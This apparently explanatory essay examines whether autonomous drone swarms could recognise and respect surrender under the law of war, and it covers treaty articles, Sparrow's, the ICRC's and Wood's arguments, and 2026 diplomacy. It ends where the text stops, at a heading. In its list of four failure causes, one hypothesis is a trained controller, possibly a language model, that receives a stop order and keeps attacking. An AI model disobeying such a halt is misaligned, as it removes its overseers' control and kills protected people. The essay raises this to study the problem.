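# Would an autonomous drone swarm stop attacking when its target surrenders? Specifying and testing the stop

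## What surrender requires of an attacker, and what a drone swarm does after launch

A soldier surrenders by making it clear that he has stopped fighting. From then on, the law of war (international humanitarian law) forbids anyone to attack him, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves after launch. It puts software and a radio network between the surrendering soldier and the commander who ordered the attack. If the swarm also picks its own targets, perhaps nobody on the attacking side is watching when the soldier surrenders.

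Some lawyers and campaigners conclude that nobody should aim such weapons at people. Others would limit where commanders use them, and a third group thinks engineers can make them stop attacking when the target surrenders. All three positions depend on the same few legal rules and the same technology.

### The legal rules

Most of the law is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

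Article 41 forbids an attacker to attack anyone he has recognised as hors de combat, or anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. He therefore can't escape the rule by not looking, because it also covers what he ought to have noticed. It is disputed whether the machine itself must notice, or only the people who send it.

The ban on attacking people who surrender matters most between surrender and capture. Prisoners of war have many rights, but only once the enemy holds them. The legal scholar Michael Cottier explains the ban as protecting people during this interval, in a commentary excerpted in the Case Matrix Network's materials on international criminal law. With drones the interval may be long, because a drone cannot take anyone prisoner.

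Article 40 deals with the plan behind an attack. It forbids a commander to order that there be no survivors, threaten this, or fight on that basis, which is known as denying quarter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies this rule to swarms. Using weapons that select human targets and cannot recognise a clear surrender may amount to fighting on a no-survivors basis, depending on how a commander uses them. The risk is greatest when they are used in swarms, because many of the strikes would then hit people already out of the fight.

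Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The article is in the part of the treaty about civilians, so whether it covers a surrendering soldier is open to argument. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, reads the wider duty of precaution as covering people hors de combat too. The question makes little difference, because Article 41 already prohibits the strike once the attacker should have recognised the surrender.

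The duty in Article 57 continues while the attack is under way, so the ICRC infers that instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own. It also argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates the weapon, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" starts. If the ICRC is right, a swarm's whole flight is part of the attack, and the duty to cancel runs from launch to impact.

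Article 37 protects the attacker in turn. It bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting his trust in legal protection in order to betray it. Feigned surrender is one of the article's examples. Perfidy also endangers people who try to surrender later. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, recount that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq some Iraqis pretended to surrender and then opened fire on approaching US Marines, in at least two separate ambushes. American soldiers afterwards became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not follow the steps of surrender correctly. Anyone who builds a stop into a weapon faces the same problem, since an enemy who learns which gesture stops the drones has a reason to fake it.

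Not every shot after a white flag is perfidy, though. At Goose Green, in the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Apparently one group of Argentines was surrendering and another was not. Buchan reports that US military lawyers distinguish such cases by who fired. It was arguably treachery if the soldiers with the flag fired, but not if others fired without knowing about it. People surrender one by one or in small groups, and software that treats a whole position as a single target cannot record that only some of the people there have surrendered.

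Customary law binds states that never joined Additional Protocol I, including the United States and Israel. Rule 47 of the ICRC's study of custom bans attacks on people "who are recognized as hors de combat", in civil wars as well as wars between states. The study has parallel rules on denying quarter, cancelling attacks and perfidy. The Hague Regulations of 1907 had already forbidden killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Rule 47 omits the Protocol's "should be" recognized, so read literally it would excuse an attacker who failed to notice that someone was hors de combat. Buchan's account of the law closes most of that gap.

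### When a surrender counts

The treaties and most military manuals don't specify what a soldier has to do. Buchan reviewed state practice and proposed three questions, and the answer to all three must be yes.

1. Has the person performed a positive act which clearly shows that he no longer intends to take part in the fighting?
2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to discern the offer?
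3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the opponent's authority?

Many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands as surrender. France and Belgium also treat the white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. According to the British manual, the flag legally only opens communication, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when a single soldier or a small party shows it. Neither retreating nor being hopelessly outgunned counts as surrender. The person surrendering must make that intention clear, and the law of war generally does not require an attacker to offer the chance first.

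The second question applies the standard of a reasonable combatant. Buchan thinks it may be too much to expect soldiers who meet the enemy at speed and at night to identify a surrender. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down at a distance may have to use night-vision goggles or good binoculars before he attacks, if he has them to hand and using them does not compromise his military aims. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades buried Iraqi soldiers in their trenches. According to a US report on the war, when someone surrenders at the last moment, his opponent may not see the surrender, may not recognise it, or may be unable to halt the assault in time.

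All three can also happen with drones, but the excuse is weaker. A charging infantry company cannot help its momentum, but somebody chose the drone's camera, wrote its software and decided how late it could still turn away, all before the battle began. The ICRC similarly argues, about protecting civilians, that a commander cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed to excuse taking no precaution if another available weapon would have allowed one.

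Buchan's third question is whether the soldier continues to obey the attacker. A soldier who refuses a reasonable order to kneel or stand still has not surrendered. This test is hard to apply when the attacker cannot speak or detain anyone. But Buchan is clear that the rule obliges the attacker only to hold fire, not to take prisoners. On that reading, the absence of a captor does not invalidate the surrender.

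As Jasutis and colleagues describe it, the US military manual adds the condition that the other side must be able to accept the surrender, meaning that taking custody is practical and safe. In their example, an anti-aircraft crew fires at one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land to collect the crew, so the offer does not put them hors de combat. Taken strictly, this condition would leave almost nobody able to surrender to a drone, yet soldiers in Ukraine have done so.

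In an earlier case, recorded in US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew reported that two Iraqi insurgents had come out of their truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer took the strict reading to an extreme, advising that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. Buchan sides with the critics of that advice and thinks people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they make it clear enough.

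### People surrender, vehicles do not

A tank or a radar is a lawful target as long as it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Equipment cannot express an intention to surrender, so surrender matters to a strike on a vehicle only because of the people inside. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a tank commander can signal surrender by turning the main gun away and having the crew climb out, but there is no agreed signal for aircrew.

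Once the crew have left the tank with their hands up, nobody may aim at them, but the tank may still be a lawful target. Buchan holds that an attack on a lawful target may injure people nearby who have surrendered, if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A swarm built to hit vehicles therefore has to deal with surrender less often than one built to hit infantry. When it does, the crew has usually surrendered late or without getting out.

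### Who picks the target

Drones differ in how much of an attack a human performs. Under remote control, a pilot watches the video and steers until impact, so a pilot who sees someone raise their hands can turn the drone away. With homing, a human marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture and flies the last stretch alone. Designers like homing because jamming is often worst near the target.

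When a machine selects the targets, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes whatever its sensors match to a stored description, such as a shape or a heat signature. The ICRC calls this description a target profile. The user does not know in advance which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when it will happen.

A drone is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense only if it selects its own targets. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the US Department of Defense, which defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They report that a UN group of government experts agreed in 2026 on a similar definition for lethal systems. The ICRC's definition excludes locking on to a target that a human chose.

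That boundary doesn't help much with surrender, because a homing drone that has lost its radio link will fly into a man with his hands up just as surely as a drone that found him by itself. It is more useful to ask who or what performs each function in an attack, as Lundgren and Wood recommend. Armed forces divide these functions into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. For surrender, it matters whether any check on the target remains between choosing it and hitting it.

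### How a swarm shares out its targets

The simplest way to assign targets to drones is to have one computer, on the ground or aboard a lead drone, hand them out from a list. In a distributed swarm, each drone computes a score for each target from its distance, remaining battery and warhead. The drones exchange scores by radio, and the drone with the best score takes the target. Engineers call this method an auction. If drone A is 300 metres from a machine-gun team and drone B, otherwise equal, is 500 metres away, A attacks the team and B takes the next target on the list.

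If the enemy shoots A down, its messages stop, the machine-gun team goes back on the list, and B takes over the target. This kind of repair is a large part of swarms' appeal to armies, but it also means that one drone breaking off its attack does not save the people targeted. If A turns away because the gunners have surrendered, and its message does not include the reason, the software treats them as a target that no drone has dealt with yet and sends B.

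Lundgren and Wood do not consider swarming a fully mature technology. Complex swarms can also behave in ways nobody designed, and the ICRC notes that users can then predict their performance only in terms of probability.

A swarm depends on radio links to its operator and between its drones. If the link to the operator fails, each drone does what its designers set in advance. It may circle and wait, fly home, land, or continue with its last instructions. Designers of a weapon may be tempted to have it continue, because otherwise an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. If the links between drones fail, the swarm splits into groups, and each group acts on the last information about the battlefield that the swarm shared.

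The alternative is an expiring permission, under which the attack stops unless someone renews the authority to continue it. The idea dates back to at least 1907, when states agreed on rules for naval contact mines. As the ICRC recalls, some of those rules required the mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them.

### Eight drones and a squad

A commander sends eight drones to attack an infantry squad. Twenty seconds before the first drone would strike, the soldiers raise their hands, and none of them shoots or runs. At 20 metres a second, a plausible speed for a small drone, the first drone is still 400 metres away.

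Buchan's first question is easy to answer here, and the third is not much harder, because nobody has disobeyed an order. The second depends on what the attacking side could have detected in those 20 seconds, and with which equipment. Suppose it could have detected the surrender, and the drones strike anyway.

What has happened is called goal persistence, the tendency of a system to keep pursuing an objective as circumstances change. The objective is whatever people built, told or trained the system to bring about. Persistence is normally useful, and armies pay for drones that have it. A drone that loses sight of a truck behind some trees and finds it again on the other side is working properly. Persistence becomes a fault when the reason for the objective has gone. In the squad's case, four separate causes could produce this fault.

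- **Surrender not seen.** Smoke hid the soldiers, the camera was too coarse at 400 metres, or the recognition software labelled men with raised hands as men with rifles.
- **Surrender not counted in the objective.** The software labelled the raised hands correctly, but the rule or formula that drives the attack gives that label no weight, so the drones fly on exactly as before.
- **Surrender not passed on.** One drone or the operator registered the surrender and sent out a stop, and jamming kept it from some of the others. Or it arrived after the last abort point, the latest moment at which a drone can still break off or divert harmlessly.
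- **Stop not obeyed.** The order arrived in time at a trained controller, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data or reward (a language model that directs drones would be one), and the controller continued the attack regardless.

Only the fourth resembles the disobedient machine that people commonly fear. The other three can happen with no artificial intelligence beyond a camera and some ordinary code, and more than one can occur in the same strike. They would all look the same to the squad, but an investigator could tell them apart using the drones' logs. The investigator would have to do so because each needs a different fix. A sharper camera would not help if the drone's objective gave surrender no weight, and even a perfect objective would not help a drone that never received the stop.

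## The case that the swarm would keep attacking and must not be aimed at people

People who want to ban autonomous weapons aimed at humans argue mostly from the first of those four causes, a surrender that the drones do not detect. They doubt that engineers can fix this, because a surrender is a message from one person to another and its meaning depends on the situation. A machine that compares sensor readings with a stored description will misread some of these messages. Nobody on the attacking side can correct the mistake, because the person who launched the weapon does not know whom it will hit. A swarm can repeat the mistake over many strikes.

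*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), worked out much of this argument. Sparrow believed it was the first detailed treatment of the ethics of the problem. The ICRC cites him on what machines cannot do and calls for a ban, though Sparrow himself stops short of calling for one.

### Reading a surrender

Sparrow grants at the start that in some settings machines will tell military targets from civilian ones very accurately, since a tank does not look much like a car. Software might even pick out enemy soldiers by detecting a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm.

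But a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet still fits that description, and so does a wounded man lying on his rifle. To spare them, the weapon has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are, for example whether a man has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. Sparrow considers this much harder than finding the man. In 2015 he thought that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving camera in natural light, let alone through smoke. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so new evidence is most likely to weaken this part of his case.

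His other reason has less to do with cameras. The actions that signal surrender differ between countries and between kinds of military unit, and the two sides in a war may follow different conventions. An observer therefore has to work out what the other person intends. Sparrow finds three intentions in a genuine surrender:

1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and to put himself under the enemy's control.
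2. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it.
3. He intends to make the signal so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

Sparrow includes the third because surrender is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performative. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is itself a promise. Likewise, a soldier who sincerely signals surrender has surrendered, and the signal turns him from a lawful target into a protected person. A posture has this effect only because of what it means, and a machine could easily miss that meaning. In the ICRC's example, a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may look, in sensor readings, much like one about to shoulder his weapon and attack.

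People are very good at reading each other's intentions, which Sparrow attributes to evolution. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn to do the same, but he claims it will probably remain difficult for "perhaps the next several decades".

Perfidy makes the task even harder, because the machine must also judge whether a surrender is sincere. Suppose some soldiers raise their hands, the drones turn away, and the soldiers open fire. Software could plausibly recognise that as treachery. But if the same soldiers raise their hands again, an attacker would have to be very sure that the first surrender was a trick and that the second is one too before attacking them.

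Sparrow thinks that even soldiers who surrender to drones in good faith may rejoin the fighting if no ground unit comes to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies that expect this may come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. Better sensors would not help, since the attacker would have seen the surrender and decided not to believe it.

### How reliable the machine would have to be

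Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and sometimes they do not bother to look. Sparrow therefore considers three standards that a machine might have to meet. The lowest is how well soldiers actually do in the field. Anyone who cares only about reducing the total harm of war should accept a machine that does as well as that. The second is how well a soldier would do by making every reasonable effort to check. The reasoning is that an army owes someone who has surrendered no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a person. The highest is near-perfection, on the grounds that people who surrender have a right not to be attacked and that human limitations do not excuse a machine.

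Sparrow doesn't choose between them. The law of surrender is closest to the middle one, since it depends on what a reasonable combatant would have recognised.

A swarm makes any of these standards harder to meet. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the eight drones attacking the squad decides for itself and recognises a surrender 95 times out of 100, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all eight hold off is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 per cent, so in roughly one attack in three, at least one drone strikes people who have surrendered. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the drones run the same software on similar pictures. All eight would then hold off more often, but when they got it wrong, several might strike at once.

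### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to require human approval for strikes. Sparrow points out that a person would have to approve every strike. If the weapon requested approval only when it detected a possible surrender, it would not do so for the surrenders it missed. Approving every strike requires a working radio link and enough time for a person to think, and armies want autonomous weapons largely so that they can do without both. The weapon would also no longer be autonomous in the usual sense, though supporters of a ban would be unlikely to object to that.

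The second remedy is to restrict what the weapon may attack. John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate, favoured this. The weapon might be allowed to attack only other unmanned machines, only forces that are firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons and not the people holding them.

- If autonomous weapons could attack only each other, there would be little reason to build them.
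- Troops who are firing have plainly not surrendered. But they would soon learn to stop firing when drones came near, which is perfectly legitimate. Sparrow grants that a weapon able to silence enemy guns just by circling overhead would be useful, though it could not attack troops on the move.
- A shot powerful enough to wreck a gun may well kill its crew.

He rejects arming the machines with "non-lethal" weapons for a similar reason. Rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with them either.

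The third idea is for every military unit to carry a beacon that transmits an internationally recognised surrender message on a set frequency. Sparrow can imagine beacons on aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but finds it hard to imagine one for every infantry unit and "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would have them. If soldiers may still surrender by raising their hands, the machine also still has to recognise raised hands. Beacons would remove that need only if states agreed that troops remain lawful targets until they switch one on. Under that agreement, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken would have no way to surrender to a machine.

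Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, because there is a rule against denying quarter but no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

Sparrow has most hope for the fourth remedy, which is to use the weapons only in kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A machine could plausibly recognise a tank crew climbing out to surrender. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Warships use flags and lights that machines already read fairly well. Surrender hardly comes up in air combat because there is no agreed signal for it. Infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle are the worst case. Sparrow's preferred remedy is therefore close to the ban that campaigners want, since both would keep the weapons away from people on foot.

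### Short flights and long hunts

A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if the person launching it can first check whether the enemy has surrendered. Sparrow calls this keeping the weapon on a tight leash. He compares it to a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes at maximum range. If the enemy ship surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime.

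A weapon is on a long leash if it travels or waits for a long time, or has a wide choice of targets. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine with orders to attack all military shipping across a large area. A drone swarm is on a tight leash if a commander can see the target squad and the drones reach it a minute after launch. If the swarm instead circles over a valley for two hours and attacks any infantry it finds, it is on a long leash, and no human has checked whether any particular soldier has surrendered.

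The torpedo comparison seems to excuse drones too easily, even when their use is tightly restricted. A torpedo can't see the crew on deck, but an attack drone often carries a camera and can turn away, and its designer could have used those abilities to look for surrender.

Sparrow's first objection to the long leash concerns precautions. A commander may calculate before launch that the swarm is unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered. But if the duty to take care is owed to each person whose life is at stake, a low average risk does not fulfil it, because nobody has considered that person's situation.

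The second objection concerns denial of quarter. Soldiers who want to surrender may have no chance to do so, and the commander knew or should have known this before launch. Sparrow allows that the commander may not want anyone to die after surrendering, and may sincerely wish the weapon were better. The objection succeeds only if the rule requires commanders to safeguard the opportunity to surrender. If it merely forbids them to deny that opportunity on purpose, many long-leash attacks would comply. The law generally does not oblige an attacker to offer a chance to surrender, which somewhat supports the narrower reading.

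Using a swarm also creates a dilemma about responsibility. If launching it counts as attacking everyone who fits its target description, then the more people fit, the greater the chance that the commander is attacking someone who has surrendered, however good the sensors are. Treating the drone as a platform that launches its own attacks, like a crewed aircraft, would avoid that result, but then it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for the deaths. The ICRC takes the first option, since it dates each attack from the moment a human activates the weapon.

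Sparrow remains "conflicted" about long-leash weapons. He thinks a low enough risk might be acceptable, and anti-tank mines are legal although they cannot recognise surrender. But launching a weapon that might strike months later, whether or not its target has surrendered, still seems wrong to him. His article is a good argument for caution, but it is not enough to justify a complete ban.

### Soldiers who may already be in the machine's power

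Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that some soldiers are hors de combat (out of the fight) even before they signal surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone "in the power" of the enemy. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a defenceless adversary is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms.

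Umbrello and Wood's main example is set in the 1991 Gulf War. A column of tanks, far from any civilians or other friendly troops, meets an Iraqi platoon armed only with rifles, which cannot damage the tanks. The tank crews see no radio the Iraqis could use to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that, from the crews' point of view, these men are out of the fight, although they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered.

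If friendly infantry were beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be even more badly outgunned, but they could kill someone, so the crews would be permitted to attack them. On this view, a soldier is protected from attack only if he cannot harm his enemy, and being unable to defend himself is not enough.

The same reasoning applies to machines. An autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, might pass over a heavily armed company in the hills on its way to kill an insurgent leader. The company cannot hurt the drone, so arguably the drone must leave it alone. If the drone were instead escorting a team of US Navy SEALs on the ground, it could attack the same company. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard for when an enemy is hors de combat, and that commanders must be able to change it as the mission changes. They want commanders to keep control of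 these weapons and do not argue for a ban.

One objection is that armies regularly and lawfully bomb and shell people who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood reply that such people can often still harm somebody else, which is why aircraft may attack infantry to support their own ground troops. They admit they have no direct answer to the case of a military train far behind the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb. They also say the Iraqis in their tank example need not count as hors de combat. The ordinary understanding of the law is against them on this point.

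Even if they are right, the argument covers few attacks by small drones. A rifleman can sometimes shoot down a small drone, and Umbrello and Wood expect that lightly armoured drones will often face enemies who are neither defenceless nor powerless. If the swarm is clearing the way for infantry, the squad under attack can also harm the soldiers following the swarm.

But the argument does add to the case for a ban, because whether someone is out of the fight can depend on facts that a drone's camera cannot show, such as whether friendly troops are nearby. In another example, tanks on a train are out of the fight because the enemy has destroyed every bridge between them and the front. Software that recognised raised hands perfectly would still miss cases like these.

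### The ICRC's case for a ban

The ICRC asks states to adopt a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The treaty would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC published this position in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with a summary and some editorial changes.

Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, within limits. The targets would have to be military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and no civilians could be present. The treaty would limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many strikes it makes. As far as feasible, a human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Otherwise it would need an effective way to destroy or disable itself.

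The argument against targeting people is largely about timing. Whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful. That is manageable if the targets are likely to keep the same legal status until the weapon reaches them, as a warship usually does. But a soldier can become a protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being wounded. Wounded people also behave in many different ways. One may lie unconscious, another may wave incoherently in pain, and a third may move towards the enemy's lines for medical help, which could easily look like an advance. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

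Having the software keep checking until the last moment would not solve the problem if, as the ICRC argues, no stored description can cover every sign that a person is protected and only humans can reliably judge the context. The case depends most on this claim, but the support for it is thin. The ICRC cites the conclusion of Sparrow's 2015 article, which says that reliable recognition may be beyond machines "in some contexts at least, for some years to come". Sparrow's statement was a cautious forecast, but the ICRC presents it as a fact about what machines can do. The claim may well still be true, but the ICRC's paper reports no test of any current system.

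Better sensors would not answer all of the ICRC's objections, however. The ICRC also considers weapons of this kind ethically unacceptable, for reasons it gives in other publications. Someone who shares that view will want the ban even if machines learn to recognise surrender better than soldiers do.

Besides the risk of denying quarter, the paper objects that complex swarms are unpredictable. If a commander can forecast only what a swarm will probably do, the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that he could direct it or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC lists "certain swarm technologies" among the weapons that its proposed ban on unpredictable systems would probably cover.

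The word "certain" matters there. Artillery shells scatter too, and gunners use them lawfully because they know roughly how far. A swarm that shares out its targets by a fixed auction might be similarly predictable if someone had tested it thoroughly. The complaint is much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, since earlier tests may no longer describe its behavior.

The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. In 1997 states banned mines that people set off, but not mines designed for vehicles. The ICRC also argues that bans work best when they are adopted before armies depend on a weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and later banned blinding lasers, both before anyone had used them on the battlefield. According to the ICRC, armies still use autonomous weapons mostly against objects, but the summary it added in March 2026 warns of recent trends towards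 looser limits on where armies use them and what they target.

Another reason to prefer a rule that applies before launch is that prosecutors could do little about the cases that worry the ICRC most. As Umbrello and Wood note, attacking someone who is hors de combat is a war crime under Additional Protocol I only if the attacker knows the person is hors de combat. A commander who sends out a swarm and never learns that his targets surrendered may therefore break Article 41 without committing a war crime.

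Even under a perfectly enforced ban, some of these deaths could still happen. The ban would not cover a homing drone that an operator has locked on to a particular soldier. A swarm aimed at tanks would also remain legal, and some of the crews would climb out to surrender. The ICRC's demand that a human be able to intervene would help those crews, but only if the order to stop reached the drones in time.

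### What states decided in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. In 2019 the convention's expert group agreed that human judgement is essential if the use of autonomous weapons is to comply with international law. In a joint statement at the United Nations in 2022, 70 states said that people must exert appropriate control over weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026.

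In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so even a very large majority cannot outvote the rest.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva, ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group is also to recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty.

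Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, both called this a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

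"Develop an instrument" is much weaker than "negotiate a treaty", because the result could be a nonbinding political declaration. If the group takes its full two years, it will finish in late 2028. Until then, a commander who wants to send a swarm against infantry is bound by the existing law of war, which some lawyers think already does most of what a ban would do.

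## The case that surrender limits where the weapon is used, not what it must recognise

Those lawyers begin with the fact that the law of war gives duties to people. Article 41 forbids attacking someone who has surrendered, but sets no requirement for what the attacker's weapon must detect. A mortar bomb cannot detect a white flag, but nobody calls mortars illegal for that reason, because the duty to hold fire belongs to the crew and their officer. If the same reasoning applies to drones, a commander may use one that cannot recognise surrender, provided he keeps it away from people who are likely to surrender.

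Wood (2026) makes this case in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Distinction is the legal duty to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and to attack only the lawful ones. In Wood's account, it protects surrendering and incapacitated soldiers as well as civilians. He argues that the duty applies to attacks, and that a weapon can meet or breach it only through how someone uses it.

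### A bomb or a drone

Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work inside with the soldiers, and an office building stands next door. He assumes the headquarters is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. The attacker can either drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably mistake a few mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians.

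A critic would say that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the attacker, who directed either weapon at the headquarters, is the only one who could have broken the law. The drone is not an agent and, like a guided missile, only carries out a process that the attacker started. If the drone is unlawful because it is bad at telling soldiers from civilians, the bomb must be unlawful too, since it cannot tell them apart at all. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone. An attacker who has both would normally have to choose the drone, because the law requires him to minimise civilian deaths.

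On this account, the commander has to know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and which protected people he should expect it to hit in the place where he wants to use it. The weapon does not have to meet a fixed standard of recognition. One with poor recognition has fewer lawful uses, but it may still have some.

The example works less well for surrender. The rule that weighs incidental deaths against military advantage mentions only civilians. Buchan would tolerate some harm to surrendered people near a lawful target, but that does not cover a weapon aimed at the surrendered man himself. The drone also goes from room to room, which gives the soldiers in the last room time to drop their weapons, whereas nobody in the building could have surrendered to the bomb. Wood expects the drone to kill them anyway, because it identifies them by their uniforms.

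### How much the attacker must notice

Sparrow thinks that a machine would have to read a soldier's intentions to recognise his surrender. Wood thinks this misreads the law, which protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker need not guess what the soldier is thinking. The usual gestures of surrender also tend to disarm the person who makes them, which gives a machine something physical to look for. Wood believes that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some already do. But his example, a family of South Korean sentry guns, rests on two articles from 2015 about what the guns were claimed to do.

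For wounds, which are harder to judge than raised hands, Wood relies on what each attacker can know. After the Second World War, an American tribunal held that a court must judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, after one of the German generals on trial. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a wounded man can no longer fight, so he must spare him. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench usually cannot tell, and the law does not require him to. For an autonomous weapon, Wood says, the standard depends on its sensors and how far it is from the fighting.

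This looks like an incentive to build weapons that can detect very little. Wood answers that a weapon's limits never excuse the commander, and instead restrict where he may use it. But he also thinks a critical enough mission could justify even a very limited system, comparing such a mission to the Allied effort to take the Rhine bridge at Remagen intact. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 41, which has no exception for important missions.

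Wood concedes in a footnote on denying quarter that every autonomous weapon arguably needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight. He infers this from Article 40, under which a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would be unlawful. If a weapon lacks this ability, commanders must use it only for single strikes, so that it cannot go on to kill people whom the first strike wounded. Wood therefore does not hold the pure version of the view, that the weapon never has to recognise anything.

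In another footnote he rejects an argument he made with Umbrello in 2021, that healthy, armed soldiers can be out of the fight because they are helpless against a stronger enemy. He now says that people are not truly defenceless until they are captured or incapacitated, because they can still choose whether to go on fighting. If he is right, a swarm has to spare fewer people, and facts that a camera cannot show matter less.

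### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Much of Wood's reasoning comes from an older legal paper, Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), which replied to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College, and Thurnher was a serving army officer. They accuse the campaigners of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is lawful but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime.

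A weapon is unlawful in itself for being indiscriminate only if it cannot be aimed properly in any of the circumstances it is intended for. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing them towards cities was plainly illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may attack tanks in a remote desert, and a warship may use one on the high seas far from shipping routes. The same weapon would be unlawful in itself if its makers intended it for cities.

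Schmitt and Thurnher's discussion of precautions is about civilians, and they say very little about surrender. Human Rights Watch had raised the case of a machine that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law already prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered. That makes the strike illegal, but it does not ensure that the machine would stop. The legal review that states carry out before adopting a new weapon would not necessarily prevent the strike either. As Schmitt and Thurnher explain, the review examines the weapon's intended use, so it would not catch a commander who sent an anti-tank swarm against infantry.

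They also argued that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That argument is now out of date. Wood points to the wide use of increasingly autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### The American position

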